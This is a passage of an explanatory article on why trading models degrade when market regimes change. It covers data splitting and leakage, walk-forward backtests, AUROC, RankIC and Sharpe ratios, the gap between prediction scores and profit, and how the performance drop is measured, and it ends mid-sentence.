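# Why financial prediction models fail when markets change, and how the drop is measured

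## How trading models are trained and tested, and what a market regime is

Financial prediction models are statistical programs that use market data, such as recent prices and trading volumes, to forecast price changes. Hedge funds, banks and private traders use them to choose what to buy and sell. Many of these models do well on the historical data used to build them, then do worse, sometimes much worse, in the months that follow. Part of the reason may be that markets pass through regimes, which are periods when returns, volatility (the size of price swings) and the links between signals and returns stay roughly stable. When the market changes from one regime to another, called a regime shift, the model is then applied to data unlike its training data.

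### From closing price to trade

A simple trading model might predict whether a stock index will rise the next day. After each day's close, a program computes a row of features, which are numbers known by then, such as the return over the past five days or the day's trading volume relative to the month's average. For past days, the builder can also attach a label, the answer the model should have given. A common label is 1 if the index closed higher the next day and 0 if it did not. Training adjusts the model until its outputs on the old features fit the old labels. A model for yes-or-no labels is called a classifier. On a new day it returns a score, such as 0.53, and a higher score means that a rise looks more likely. A rule then turns the score into a position, for example by buying above 0.52, selling below 0.48 and staying out in between.

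With hundreds of stocks, a ranking usually replaces the threshold. The label may be whether a stock is in the top tenth of stocks tomorrow, or the stock's future return. The trader buys the stocks with the highest scores and sells short those with the lowest, which means borrowing shares and selling them, hoping to buy them back cheaper. This long-short portfolio earns money when the stocks bought outperform the stocks sold short, even if the whole market falls.

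Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, simulated this whole process for up to 100 US stocks with some exposure to AI. The model combines many small decision trees and uses 39 features, including momentum, volatility and company fundamentals, to predict how each stock will do over the next 20 trading days relative to a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index. Once a month, the simulated strategy buys the ten stocks with the highest predictions and shorts the ten with the lowest, in equal amounts. Trading costs are 10 basis points (0.10%) per leg, which reduces the return by about 1% a year at the strategy's usual turnover.

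In such a simulation, a score that uses today's closing price comes too late to trade at that price. Deep, Deep and Lamptey (2025), in *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading*, therefore place each order after the close and fill it the next morning at a price slightly worse than the open.

### Splitting the data by date

Suppose a builder develops a model on data from 2015 to 2020. The in-sample data are those used to fit the model or choose between versions of it. A same-period holdout also comes from 2015 to 2020, but the builder uses it for neither purpose. Out-of-sample data are any data not used for fitting or choosing, though in trading the term usually means later data, here from 2021 onwards. Out-of-distribution data come from a different distribution than the training data, and out-of-sample data are not always out-of-distribution. If the market had behaved the same way in 2021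 as it did from 2015 to 2020, the 2021 data would be out-of-sample but not out-of-distribution.

In much of machine learning, a builder can shuffle the examples and set aside a random fifth for testing. With market data, this can badly overstate how well a model predicts. Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, simulated a market of 3,000 days whose returns were pure noise, so a sound test should have found no predictive skill. Li split the days at random into five groups and tested on each group in turn after training on the other four. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.32 with the outcomes.

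Li's label was the total return over the next 20 days, so the labels of consecutive trading days share 19 of their 20 days and correlate at 0.95. The features, averages of past returns, also change slowly. Li's model forecast each day by copying the label of the most similar training day, which was often only a few days away, so its label covered most of the same returns. When Li removed all training days within two days of the test day, the false correlation fell from 0.34 to 0.13. With ten days removed on each side it was 0.01, and with sixteen or more it was about zero.

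A careful test leaves a gap between training and test data. If a label looks *h* days ahead, the last few training rows contain returns from the test period, which no trader could have known on the first day of that period. *4Cast Lab* (2026), a paper on a forecasting app, gives the rule for the simplest case, which is to delete the last *h* − 1 training rows. *ORCA* (2026), a study of rallies and crashes in the S&P 500 index of large US companies, uses a ten-day gap for a ten-day label. Sanderink leaves a gap of 90 trading days because the same experiment also tests 90-day labels.

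Even with a gap between training and test data, the training data should still come first. Li also split the noise into five consecutive blocks, trained on four and tested on the other, and got a correlation of 0.004, close to the zero expected for noise, although most of those tests used training data from after the test block. But the simulated market never changed. In a real market, a model trained on 2022 and tested on 2020 has learned from a regime that nobody in 2020 had seen. Li notes that such a test shows whether the model could have fitted that era, not whether a trader could have made money at the time.

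### Walk-forward tests

A backtest is any simulation of a trading rule on past data. A walk-forward test is a backtest that imitates real trading by training a model on past data, testing it on the period that follows, then moving forward in time and repeating. Deep and his co-authors train on 252 trading days, about a year, and test on the next 63, about a quarter, then slide both windows forward by 63 days. Ten years of data on 100 US stocks gave them 34 consecutive test periods.

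Their training window rolls forward, so old data drop out. Sanderink uses an expanding window, adding a month of data to the training set each month, refitting the model, and using it to score the next month. Sanderink did this 109 times between 2016 and early 2025.

Li proves that when training always comes before testing, as in this method, the share of the sample used to train the earliest model plus the share used for testing cannot exceed one. A builder who wants to test on 90% of the history can therefore train the first model on at most 10% of it.

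A walk-forward test also loses its value if the builder keeps adjusting the model to improve the results, because the test data then help to choose the model. To avoid this, Sanderink reserved the data from January 2024 to February 2025 for a single evaluation. Any number of revisions was allowed during the development period, which ran to the end of 2023, but none after the final evaluation.

### AUROC, RankIC and the Sharpe ratio

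AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a classifier's scores separate two outcomes. It equals the probability that a random positive case has a higher score than a random negative one, and *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) describes how to compute it by counting pairs. Suppose a model gave scores of 0.62, 0.55 and 0.48 to three days when the market rose, and 0.51 and 0.44 to two days when it fell. The up day has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of an up day and a down day (the exception is 0.48 against 0.51), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it does not change with the threshold a trader sets for predicting a rise.

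The rank information coefficient, or RankIC, is the correlation between a model's ranking of assets and the ranking of their later returns. *LambdaRankIC* (2026) describes the usual practice of computing it for each period and averaging over time. Suppose a model ranks five stocks from 1 to 5, and their returns turn out to rank 3rd, 1st, 5th, 2nd and 4th. The differences in rank are 2, 1, 2, 2 and 1, and their squares add up to 14, so the standard formula gives 1 − 6 × 14 / (5 × 24) = 0.3. A perfect ranking scores 1, a perfectly reversed one scores −1, and one unrelated to later returns scores about 0.

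The Sharpe ratio measures trading performance rather than forecast accuracy. It is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of the returns, usually annualised. For example, four monthly excess returns of +2%, −1%, +3% and 0% have an average of 1% and a standard deviation of 1.83%, which gives a ratio of 0.55 per month. Multiplying by the square root of 12 gives 1.9 per year, though four months are far too few for a reliable estimate. Some calculations leave out the risk-free rate. Sanderink and the Deep team both divide the plain average return by the standard deviation.

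### How weak real signals are

The toy examples above make trading models look better than they usually are. An AUROC slightly above 0.5 is normal for predicting the direction of a liquid market. *A Frequency-Controlled Comparison of Tick- and Minute-Based Information Bars for Cryptocurrency Markets* (2026) divided cryptocurrency trading into intervals in many different ways and trained several classifiers on each version. The best classifier for each version reached an out-of-sample AUROC between 0.498 and 0.596, with most between 0.50 and 0.54.

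Predictions are better over very short horizons. *The Quarter-Hour Effect* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.60 across six cryptocurrency futures for predicting the direction of the price in the first ten seconds after each quarter-hour. But the predictable movement was worth only about a twentieth of the fees for opening and closing a position.

Stock rankings are no stronger. In *Which Past Matters?*, Chalvatzis (2026) refitted twelve versions of a neural network every month on up to 1,000 US stocks and tested them from January 2025 to October 2026. The best single version had a RankIC of 0.019 for returns over the next five minutes, after removing the effect of five common risk factors. The average of all twelve forecasts had a RankIC of 0.037 in the first half of 2025, 0.003 in the second half and 0.010 in 2026. Sanderink's ranker had a median RankIC of 0.091 in the development period,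 which is high for this kind of work, and 0.017 in the locked period.

A model can score much higher accuracy because its prediction target is easier. In *A Statistical-Finance Benchmark for Same-Day Directional Stock Prediction*, Chen (2026) got 71% accuracy with plain logistic regression on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, compared with 53% for always guessing "up". But the model predicts, after the market opens, whether that day's close will be higher than the previous day's close. If the price has jumped overnight, the opening price already reveals much of the answer. Chen acknowledges this and does not claim a trading profit.

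Weak signals are also hard to distinguish from chance. The strategy of Deep and his co-authors earned 0.55% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 0.33, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.34). They calculate that reliably detecting an effect of this size would take about 540 test periods, or 135 years at one per quarter.

### Two ways for the data to change

When market conditions change, a model's inputs may change, or how they relate to outcomes may. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs while their relationship to outcomes stays the same. For example, Deep and colleagues report that the VIX, an index of the S&P 500 volatility implied by option prices, averaged 14.5 from 2017 to 2019 and peaked at 82.7 in 2020. Decision trees trained only on the calm years would have treated a VIX of 80 like the highest value in their training data, because they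 had no examples beyond it. Their forecasts could therefore have failed even if the relationship between inputs and outcomes had stayed the same.

Concept shift is a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, so that the same inputs imply a different outcome. It probably affected Sanderink's ranker in 2021, when investors turned to "meme stocks", shares that small investors bid up together over social media. For 90-day returns, the ranker's median RankIC over the development period was 0.206. In 2021 the average was about −0.07, so stocks with high scores did slightly worse than those with low scores. In 2024, when money moved between AI themes, the average was about zero. Sanderink found that market volatility showed no sign of either breakdown.

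The diagnosis is less certain than the RankIC figures. A steady VIX shows that one input didn't change, but others may have. Real shifts tend to mix both kinds.

### Three ways to label a regime

The easiest way to define market regimes is by date. Chen treats 2007–2012 as a crisis, 2013–2019 as a bull market and 2020–2023 as the COVID era, and finds that one model, a tree ensemble, had accuracies of 61%, 56% and 65% in those periods. Such labels are easy to understand but imprecise. Chen's "crisis" includes several years in which US stocks were recovering.

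Another method sets a threshold on volatility. Deep and his co-authors call a period high-volatility if the realised volatility of SPY reaches 0.02, which makes 2015–2019 a low-volatility period and 2020–2024 a high-volatility one. Their strategy lost 0.16% a quarter in the first period and gained 0.60% a quarter in the second. (These figures do not average out to the 0.14% they report overall, so the size of the difference is only rough.) Sanderink sorts days by where the VIX stands within its range over 252 trading days and splits them into thirds. He found the opposite pattern, with a median correlation between score and return of 0.182 in the calmest third and 0.071 in the most volatile. A regime that hurts one strategy may therefore suit another.

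The third method goes back to the economist James Hamilton, who in 1989 treated the regime as a hidden state. The state switches at random with fixed probabilities, returns behave differently in each state, and the statistician uses the returns to infer the most likely state on each day. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (Poudel, 2026) uses two states, calm and crisis. If a calm day has a 2% chance of turning into a crisis and a crisis day an 8% chance of turning calm, crises last 12.5 days on average and make up a fifth of all days in the long run. The researcher has to choose the number of states but doesn't need to set any dates or cut-offs.

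All of these labels are usually assigned in hindsight. Nobody in 2013 knew that a bull market would run to 2019. Researchers also tend to fit hidden-state models to the whole history at once, so a crash next month can affect the label for today. A trailing measure like Sanderink's VIX percentile avoids hindsight, but it describes only the present. Poudel tested how much hindsight helps, using 25 years of stock indices from around the world. A penalty based on the share of crisis days in the coming period had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the gap between training and later error. When Poudel estimated the same penalty from training data alone, the correlation was no longer significant.

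Researchers offer three explanations when a model's results fall after its training period. The edge may never have been real, only a product of the search that found it or of information that leaked into the test. It may have been real until the market's behaviour changed. Or it may have been real until other traders found it and removed it.

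## Why a good prediction score need not make money

All three explanations concern an edge that disappears. A model can also lose money while its prediction score holds steady, because turning a forecast into a profit takes several more steps.

Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, asked why firms pay for professional forecasts when the usual error measures, such as root-mean-squared error, often rate a naive forecast about as highly. They found only very weak links between those measures and the profit a forecast earned. Dorfman and McIntosh (1997), in *Economic Criteria for Evaluating Commodity Price Forecasts*, add that the forecasts were of Treasury bill rates, that the correlation between error and profit often had the wrong sign, and that forecasts with more accurate direction did tend to be more profitable. The 1991 result is therefore stronger evidence against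 measures of error size than against hit rates or AUROC, which assess direction, though predicting direction well does not guarantee a profit either.

### From a hit rate to a Sharpe ratio

Suppose a trader makes one bet a day, gaining 1% with probability *p* and losing 1% otherwise. The average return, in per cent, is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1. Every squared return is 1, and the variance is the average squared return minus the square of the average, or 1 − (2*p* − 1)², which simplifies to 4*p*(1 − *p*). The standard deviation is therefore 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)). Dividing the average by the standard deviation gives the Sharpe ratio of one bet (leaving out the risk-free rate). If the bets are independent, multiplying by the square root of the 252 trading days in a year annualises it:

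Sharpe ratio = (2*p* − 1) / (2√(*p*(1 − *p*))) × √252

RiskLab AI's *Investing Smartly*, a tutorial on strategy risk, gives the same formula for any number of bets a year.

With a 53% hit rate, the average return is 0.06% a day and the standard deviation is 0.998%, so the annual Sharpe ratio is 0.95, which many funds would be happy with. If each trade costs 0.05%, the average return falls to 0.01% a day while the standard deviation stays the same, so the Sharpe ratio drops to 0.16. The trader then needs a hit rate of 52.5% to break even.

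Losses that are larger than gains on average have a similar effect. If the hit rate is *p*, the average gain is *g* and the average loss is *l*, the average return is *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l* and the standard deviation is (*g* + *l*)√(*p*(1 − *p*)). With gains of 1.0% and losses of 1.1%, the trader with a 53% hit rate earns 0.013% a day before costs, a Sharpe ratio of 0.20. The 0.05% cost lowers the Sharpe ratio to −0.56.

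The Sharpe ratio also depends on how often the trader bets. The same trader betting once a week would have a Sharpe ratio of 0.43 before costs, and would need a hit rate of about 56.6% to get back to 0.95. AUROC bears only on the hit rate, which is one of three things that determine a strategy's profitability according to pymlfinance's *Strategy Risk*, a guide to a software library for financial machine learning. The other two are trading frequency and the ratio of average win to average loss.

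### From AUROC to a hit rate

An AUROC can be converted into a hit rate if we assume that up days and down days are equally common, and that the model's scores on each follow normal distributions with the same spread, with the up-day mean *d* standard deviations higher. The difference between a random up-day score and a random down-day score has mean *d* and standard deviation √2, so the AUROC is Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. A trader who buys when the score is above the midpoint between the two means and sells when it is below is right with probability Φ(*d*/2). On these assumptions, a 53% hit rate corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.542.

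The conversion from AUROC to hit rate works well in at least one real case. The average AUROC of 0.601 in *The Quarter-Hour Effect* converts to a hit rate of 57.2%, and the paper reported an accuracy of 57.1%.

Combining the two steps gives a rough table for a trader who bets once a day on moves of 1%:

| AUROC | Hit rate | Sharpe ratio, no costs | Sharpe ratio, 0.05% cost per trade |
|---|---|---|---|
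| 0.51 | 50.7% | 0.22 | −0.57 |
| 0.52 | 51.4% | 0.45 | −0.34 |
| 0.54 | 52.8% | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 0.56 | 54.3% | 1.35 | 0.56 |
| 0.60 | 57.1% | 2.28 | 1.48 |

The break-even AUROC is about 0.535, and most of the cryptocurrency classifiers in the previous section scored between 0.50 and 0.54. The table also assumes that every move is the same size, that the trader bets every day and that the bets are independent, none of which is true in real trading.

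### The size of the moves

In an AUROC, a pair of days counts the same whether the market moved 0.1% or 5%. Suppose the market rises on three days, by 3%, 0.5% and 0.5%, and falls on three others by the same amounts. Two models rank the six days from most to least likely to rise:

| Rank | What happened on model A's day | What happened on model B's day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3% | +0.5% |
| 2 | +0.5% | +0.5% |
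| 3 | −0.5% | −3% |
| 4 | +0.5% | +3% |
| 5 | −0.5% | −0.5% |
| 6 | −3% | −0.5% |

Each model ranks the up day above the down day in eight of the nine possible pairs, so both have an AUROC of 0.89. A trader who buys on the top three days and sells short on the bottom three is right on four of the six days with either model. With model A the trader makes 6%. With model B the trader loses 4%, because the one pair it misranks is the day with the big gain and the day with the big loss.

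Model builders can define the label so that it partly reflects the size of a price move. *Forecasting Economically Significant Bitcoin Moves* (2026) counts an example as positive only if Bitcoin rises by more than 5% over the next seven days, which happens 26% of the time. This trains the model to predict moves large enough to cover the cost of a trade. But a 6% rise and a 30% rise still get the same label, as do a 4% rise and a 20% fall.

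### The threshold

A trader also has to decide which scores are high enough to act on. *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* argues for evaluating forecasts by the decisions they serve, starting with the case of two outcomes and two actions. If a trader can either buy or stay out, and *p* is the probability of a rise, *g* the gain, *l* the loss and *c* the cost of trading, buying is profitable on average when *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l* is greater than *c*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than (*l* + *c*)/(*g* + *l*). With gains of 1.0%, losses of 1.1% and a cost of 0.05%, the trader should buy only when the probability of a rise is above 54.8%.

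This rule requires the scores to be real probabilities, meaning that the market rises on 55% of the days with a score of 0.55. AUROC doesn't measure this because it depends only on the order of the scores. If all six of model A's scores were above 0.52 and in the same order, the AUROC would still be 0.89, but a trader who bought whenever the score passed 0.52 would buy every day and make nothing.

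Ahmad, Kashif and colleagues (2026) ran into a version of this problem in *Quantum vs. Classical Machine Learning* when predicting whether the S&P 500 would rise the next day. They compared an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward, with a version that replaces parts of it with small quantum circuits simulated on ordinary computers. They used AUROC to decide when to stop training and which version of each model to keep. They then chose the buying and shorting thresholds that gave the highest Sharpe ratio on the last tenth of the development data. Each change of position cost 0.05%.

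| Period | AUROC, quantum | AUROC, classical | Sharpe, quantum | Sharpe, classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2009 | 0.545 | 0.533 | 0.39 | −0.05 |
| 2018–2019 | 0.517 | 0.507 | 1.26 | 0.50 |
| 2020–2021 | 0.529 | 0.518 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| 2022–2024 | 0.543 | 0.535 | −0.69 | 1.52 |

The quantum model had the higher AUROC in all four periods but the higher Sharpe ratio in only two. From 2022 to 2024 it lost 15% a year while the classical model gained 35%, although their volatility was about the same. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the quantum model's thresholds did not carry over to the new period.

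These results show that two models with nearly the same AUROC can have returns 50 percentage points a year apart. The differences in AUROC are too small to show that the quantum model ranks days better. They are about 0.01, while a single AUROC has a standard error of about 0.02 even over 750 trading days, roughly the length of the longest period.

### Costs, stakes and correlated bets

The cryptocurrency forecasts in *The Quarter-Hour Effect* are an extreme case of fees exceeding the gains from accurate prediction. Prices in the six contracts studied move by about 3 basis points in a typical ten seconds, and by about a quarter more at the start of a quarter-hour. A trader who is right 57% of the time keeps 14% of the average move (57 wins minus 43 losses in every hundred trades), or about half a basis point. The measured gain is also about half a basis point, roughly a twentieth of the fees.

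A market that never closes has 96 quarter-hours a day. For equal-sized moves, the formula above turns that hit rate into an annual Sharpe ratio of about 27 before costs, which no trader could achieve. The researchers suggest that people who have to trade anyway could use the forecasts to decide when to place or cancel an order, since they pay the fee regardless.

Two models with the same AUROC can also require very different amounts of trading. If a model's scores change so much that the trader pays 0.05% every trading day, costs come to 12.6% a year, compared with 0.6% if positions change only once a month. *When Alpha Disappears* (2026), a benchmark for detecting leakage in backtests, computes an AUROC across stocks each day but emphasises the Sharpe ratio after costs of 0.05%, because the ratio reflects ranking, turnover and costs.

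Bet size matters too. Suppose the 53% trader faces moves of 0.5% on half of all days and 2% on the other half, and bets the same amount every day. The Sharpe ratio before costs is then 0.82 instead of 0.95, because the volatile days add proportionally more risk than return. If the trader can identify the volatile days in advance and bets a quarter as much on them, the ratio returns to 0.95 with the same forecasts.

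Finally, a model's bets can be correlated, because stocks tend to rise and fall together. Ten independent bets a day, each with a 53% hit rate, would raise the Sharpe ratio from 0.95 to about 3.0. If the outcomes of each pair of bets instead have a correlation of 0.5, the ten bets are equivalent to only 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent bets, and the Sharpe ratio is 1.29. Adding more stocks with the same correlation could never raise it above 1.35.

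### When the errors happen

Dorfman and McIntosh noted that when a forecast is right can matter more than how often it is right, because the size of price changes varies over time. Using daily prices of corn and soybean futures, they generated random forecasts that were right on a chosen share of days, then simulated 5,000 years of trading a single contract at each level of accuracy. With 1988 prices and 55% accuracy, a trader who hardly minded risk would have valued the forecasts at about −$1,700 for corn and +$6,400 for soybeans. Soybean prices offered much larger potential gains, with perfect forecasts worth about $120,000 on soybeans and $37,000 on corn.

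At 60% accuracy, trading corn earned an average of about $2,500 per simulated year. The paper's adjustments for risk imply a standard deviation of about $4,500 between years, so if profits were roughly normally distributed, nearly three in ten years lost money. The simulated years used the same prices and differed only in which days the forecasts got right and, slightly, in how many.

The same problem arises outside trading. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) treats a macroeconomic model's improvement over a benchmark in each period as an investment return and computes a Sharpe ratio from these returns. Some models with very similar average improvements had very different ratios because some made steadier gains than others.

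A score can also mislead because part of the move is over before the forecast exists, as with Chen's same-day forecasts. In another experiment, Ahmad and colleagues predicted the direction of the S&P 500 with an AUROC of 0.77, using same-day returns from Asian and European markets. But the European markets close two hours after New York opens, and the predicted move starts at the previous day's close, so a trader who waits for the inputs misses some of it.

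Sometimes a pattern holds on average but changes from year to year. In *A Validated Volatility-Volume-Gap Classifier for Regime Identification in MNQ Intraday Data*, Mesfin (2026) looked for unusual days in a small futures contract on the Nasdaq-100. These were days when the overnight price gap, the move in the first half-hour and the opening volume were all in the top third of their past values. Only 40 of the 947 days between December 2021 and August 2025 qualified. On those days, a strong opening move tended to be followed by a move the other way in the last half-hour (p = 0.016).

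Mesfin tested eight trading rules on these days, and all of them failed. The best one bet on the late reversal and made 7.8 points per trade after costs over 127 trades, but its t-statistic was 1.46, below the 2.0 that Mesfin required. Because the profit on a single trade had a standard deviation of about 60 points, reaching 2.0 would take about 240 trades, and the classifier picks only about ten days a year. The rule also lost money in 2024, when prices on the selected days kept drifting upwards instead of reversing.

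Mesfin concludes that the pattern is real but not tradable. The second claim is better supported than the first. The opening move explains only 4.6% of the variation in the last half-hour, and the paper's roughly 125 observations come from just 40 days, so they can't all be independent. Mesfin also emphasizes that prices fell back from their peak before the close 78% of the time, compared with an expected 50%, but a pure random walk checked at the same twelve half-hourly points would peak before the last one about 83% of the time.

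### Equal accuracy, unequal profit

*Tabular Deep Learning for Algorithmic Trading* (Le Grice, 2026) gives a recent example of the gap between prediction scores and profit in stock selection. It used daily data on about 300 large US companies from 2015 to 2025. Each day, it sorted the stocks into three classes by their next-day return: "long" for the top tenth, "short" for the bottom tenth and "hold" for the rest. The models were logistic regression, XGBoost (a tree ensemble), a plain neural network, and two neural networks designed for tables of data, TabNet and FT-Transformer. A hybrid averaged the rankings of XGBoost and TabNet.

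Le Grice tuned the models for trading results in 2022, 2023 and 2024 together, years in which the S&P 500 fell by 19%, rose by 26% and rose by 25%. For each of those years, the model trained on an expanding window that began in 2015. Le Grice then retrained the chosen versions on all the data up to 2024 and tested them on 2025. The hybrid bought six stocks and shorted six others every day, at a cost of 2.2 basis points per trade. The results for 2025 were:

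| Model | Accuracy | F1 score | Correct "long" calls | Correct "short" calls | Return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.789 | 0.365 | 23.3% | 24.0% | −5.7% | −0.63 |
| FT-Transformer | 0.792 | 0.351 | 22.7% | 24.6% | 3.1% | 0.06 |
| TabNet | 0.789 | 0.355 | 22.3% | 22.9% | 9.3% | 0.44 |
| Plain neural network | 0.795 | 0.346 | 24.7% | 24.7% | 17.3% | 0.77 |
| XGBoost | 0.794 | 0.344 | 23.9% | 23.9% | 33.6% | 1.37 |
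| Hybrid | 0.793 | 0.354 | 24.0% | 25.4% | 51.3% | 2.44 |

Every model's accuracy is about 0.79, while always predicting "hold" would have scored about 0.80. The F1 score, which combines the share of a model's predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it identifies, should be more informative when most cases are "hold". But logistic regression had the best F1 score and the worst return, while XGBoost had the worst F1 score and the best return of any single model.

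Le Grice gives two reasons. Accuracy mostly reflects how well a model identifies stocks the strategy won't trade. Even among the "long" and "short" calls, a correct call counts the same whether the stock moves a little or a lot. Volatility may be a third reason. Volatile stocks often end up in the top or bottom tenth, so a model can beat the 10% expected from random picks by choosing them without predicting their direction. This would fit the results for logistic regression, which was right on about 24% of its calls in each direction and still lost money.

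The study gives less evidence of what made the hybrid so profitable. Le Grice acknowledges running no control with models tuned on a single regime, so it is unclear whether tuning on three different years helped. The hybrid's Sharpe ratios were 0.22, 0.08 and 1.32 in the three years used to choose it, then 2.44 in the year it had not seen. Overfitting would normally produce the opposite pattern, but a lucky year would explain the result as well as a robust model would. Much of the hybrid's lead dates from April 2025, when the US announced new tariffs and then paused them.

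There are other reasons to expect weaker results in practice. Le Grice tried about 161 configurations and did not keep the records needed to adjust the Sharpe ratio for that. The sample includes only companies that were in the S&P 500 at the end of the period, which excludes many that did badly, and the costs leave out the fees for borrowing shares to short. The hybrid's return also depends heavily on the number of positions, falling from 51% with six stocks on each side to 26% with ten.

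### Why statistical scores still help

Even a trader who cares only about profit has reason to look at AUROC and accuracy, mainly because profit is a very noisy measure of skill.

When all moves are the same size and there are no trading costs, the Sharpe ratio is no noisier than the hit rate, because its formula is also the test statistic for whether the hit rate differs from 50%. For example, a 53% hit rate over 252 days is 0.95 standard errors above chance, and the Sharpe ratio is also 0.95. But real moves vary in size, so a few big days can decide a year's profit without changing the hit rate much.

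A portfolio also uses only a small part of the forecasts. Le Grice's hybrid held 12 of 300 stocks, whereas an AUROC would use all 300 forecasts. If a model tries to pick the top 30 of 300 stocks every day for a year, and the stocks are independent, its average daily AUROC has a standard error of about 0.0035. A score of 0.52 would then be more than five standard errors above chance. The true error is larger, perhaps several times larger, because stocks in the same industry move together. By comparison, an annualized Sharpe ratio of 1 is only about one standard error above zero after a year. *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) warns that investors routinely draw false confidence from such figures.

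Le Grice's robustness test shows how unstable profit can be. Adding random noise to the inputs, equal to 5% of each feature's standard deviation, barely changed the hybrid's predicted probabilities but cut its Sharpe ratio from 2.44 to 1.13. The ratio was 1.53 with 10% noise and 0.04 with 20%. The smallest disturbance removed more than half of the Sharpe ratio, which contradicts Le Grice's description of slow degradation followed by collapse.

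Pomorski and Gorse (2023), in *Improving Portfolio Performance Using a Novel Method for Predicting Financial Regimes*, recommend measuring both prediction and trading performance. Their model labels market periods as bullish, bearish or other, and they judged its trading by the Sortino ratio, which resembles the Sharpe ratio but counts only downward swings as risk. They note that a high Sortino ratio could be luck, which a classification score near zero would reveal. Their model's classification score, a correlation between predicted and actual labels, was about 0.43 for the bullish and bearish labels. They say a model predicting price direction from past closing prices would rarely exceed 0.05.

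Their study also gives a reason not to rely on that score alone. In preliminary tests, trading against the model's predictions made money, so they sold short when it forecast a bullish period and bought when it forecast a bearish one. The model predicted the labels well, but the labels were not the same as future price rises. A high score is evidence of skill at the task it measures, which in Le Grice's case may have been finding volatile stocks.

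### Training on profit directly

Another response is to train the model directly on trading results. In the fullest version, the training procedure turns the model's scores into positions, subtracts trading costs, computes the Sharpe ratio of the resulting returns and adjusts the model to increase it. The positions have to vary smoothly with the scores, because a hard threshold gives the training algorithm no direction in which to adjust the model. This trains the model to give more weight to big moves and to avoid trades that don't cover their costs.

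A milder version fits the model to labels as usual and uses the trading result only to choose its settings. Pomorski and Gorse chose settings by the Sortino ratio after costs, which they put at 0.40% for buying and selling a stock. Le Grice scored each setting with 40% of the weight on return, 40% on the Sharpe ratio and 20% on the largest fall from a peak, and heavily penalized any setting that lost money in one of the three years.

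The price is a much smaller amount of information. Le Grice's data contain about 750,000 examples of a stock on a given day, but only about 2,500 trading days. A portfolio produces one return a day, so the three tuning years supply about 750 numbers for comparing 30 settings of each model. If all 30 settings were worthless and their results independent, the best would still show an average Sharpe ratio of about 1.2 over the three years by luck. (In practice the settings resemble one another, which lowers that figure.)

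*Forecasting Economically Significant Bitcoin Moves* trains the model with a pairwise ranking loss, which raises the AUROC by penalising the model when a negative example scores above a positive one. It then sets the trading thresholds for profit. Noise in profits therefore affects only the thresholds, but that was enough to make Ahmad and colleagues' quantum model lose money despite having the best AUROC of 2022–2024. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) reports forecasting and portfolio performance separately and applies the same portfolio rule to every model, so that any difference in profit comes from the forecasts and not from how each model's trades were tuned.

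## How the drop between training and later periods is measured

A model that scores well on its training data and badly a year later may have fitted noise, or the market may have changed. These two scores alone aren't enough to tell the explanations apart. A third score, on data from the training period that was held out of training, helps but doesn't fully separate them.

### Three scores instead of two

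A classifier built on daily data from 2015 to 2020 might have an AUROC of 0.64 on the days used to fit it, 0.56 on held-out days from the same period, and 0.53 on data from 2021 onwards. The fall of 0.08 between the training days and the holdout mainly reflects overfitting, because both sets of days come from the same market conditions. The fall of 0.03 between the holdout and the later period mainly reflects shift, because the builder used neither to fit the model.

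One way to build the holdout is to reserve blocks of dates throughout the era, such as one month in every six, with a gap on each side as long as the period each label covers. Some training data then come after some test data, which is acceptable when the goal is only to measure how well the model learned the era. Reserving stocks instead of dates is riskier, because a model that memorised a bad week for airlines will also score well on an airline missing from its training data.

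Several things can distort the measured drop, and the most common is probably picking the model with the best holdout score. Suppose a builder tries 20 versions, each with a true AUROC of 0.54, and keeps the one that scores best on a 500-day holdout. The standard error of each score is about 0.026, so if the errors are independent, the winner will score about 0.588 on average. In the later period its score will fall back to about 0.54, and the drop of nearly 0.05 will look like shift even though the market did not change.

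A model can also learn patterns specific to its training period, which a holdout set from the same period won't expose. If technology stocks rose throughout 2015–2020, a model that learned to buy them will do well on a holdout from those years, and the failure will only appear later. Whether to call this overfitting or distribution shift is partly a matter of taste.

A model may also score lower because the later period is harder to predict. *ControlledShifts* (2026), which studies the prediction of road users' paths for self-driving cars, accounts for this by comparing each model with a counterpart trained without the shift. A trading version would train a new model on part of the later period and test it on the rest. If the old and new models both score 0.53, the market has become less predictable and the old model's age has not hurt it. If the new model scores 0.56 and the old one 0.53,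 the old one is out of date. This test requires enough later data to train the new model.

Finally, the comparison should change only the date. Khanna, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *History Rhymes*, trained models on the S&P 500 from 2007 to 2023 and tested them on Apple and Exxon shares in 2024. Their model based on prices and volumes had an AUROC of 0.82 in cross-validation on the index and 0.57 on Apple. Both the asset and the year changed, and the design doesn't separate their effects. Scores for Apple before 2024 and for the index in 2024 would have helped. The 0.82 is also far above what is usual in liquid markets, so an easily predicted label or a data leak may account for part of the drop.

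### AUROC lost and AUROC kept

The simplest measure of the drop is a subtraction:

AUROC difference = AUROC on the holdout − AUROC in the later period

This measure does not depend on how often the market rises, so it is useful for comparing one model across periods. It is less useful for comparing different models because, as *ControlledShifts* points out, a weak model's score can fall only slightly before it reaches chance. A classifier that falls from 0.51 to 0.50 loses only 0.01, even though it no longer predicts better than chance.

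Dividing one raw score by the other is worse. A fall from 0.56 to 0.53 is a loss of about 5% of the score, but 0.5 is chance, so the model has lost half its edge. The better ratio is

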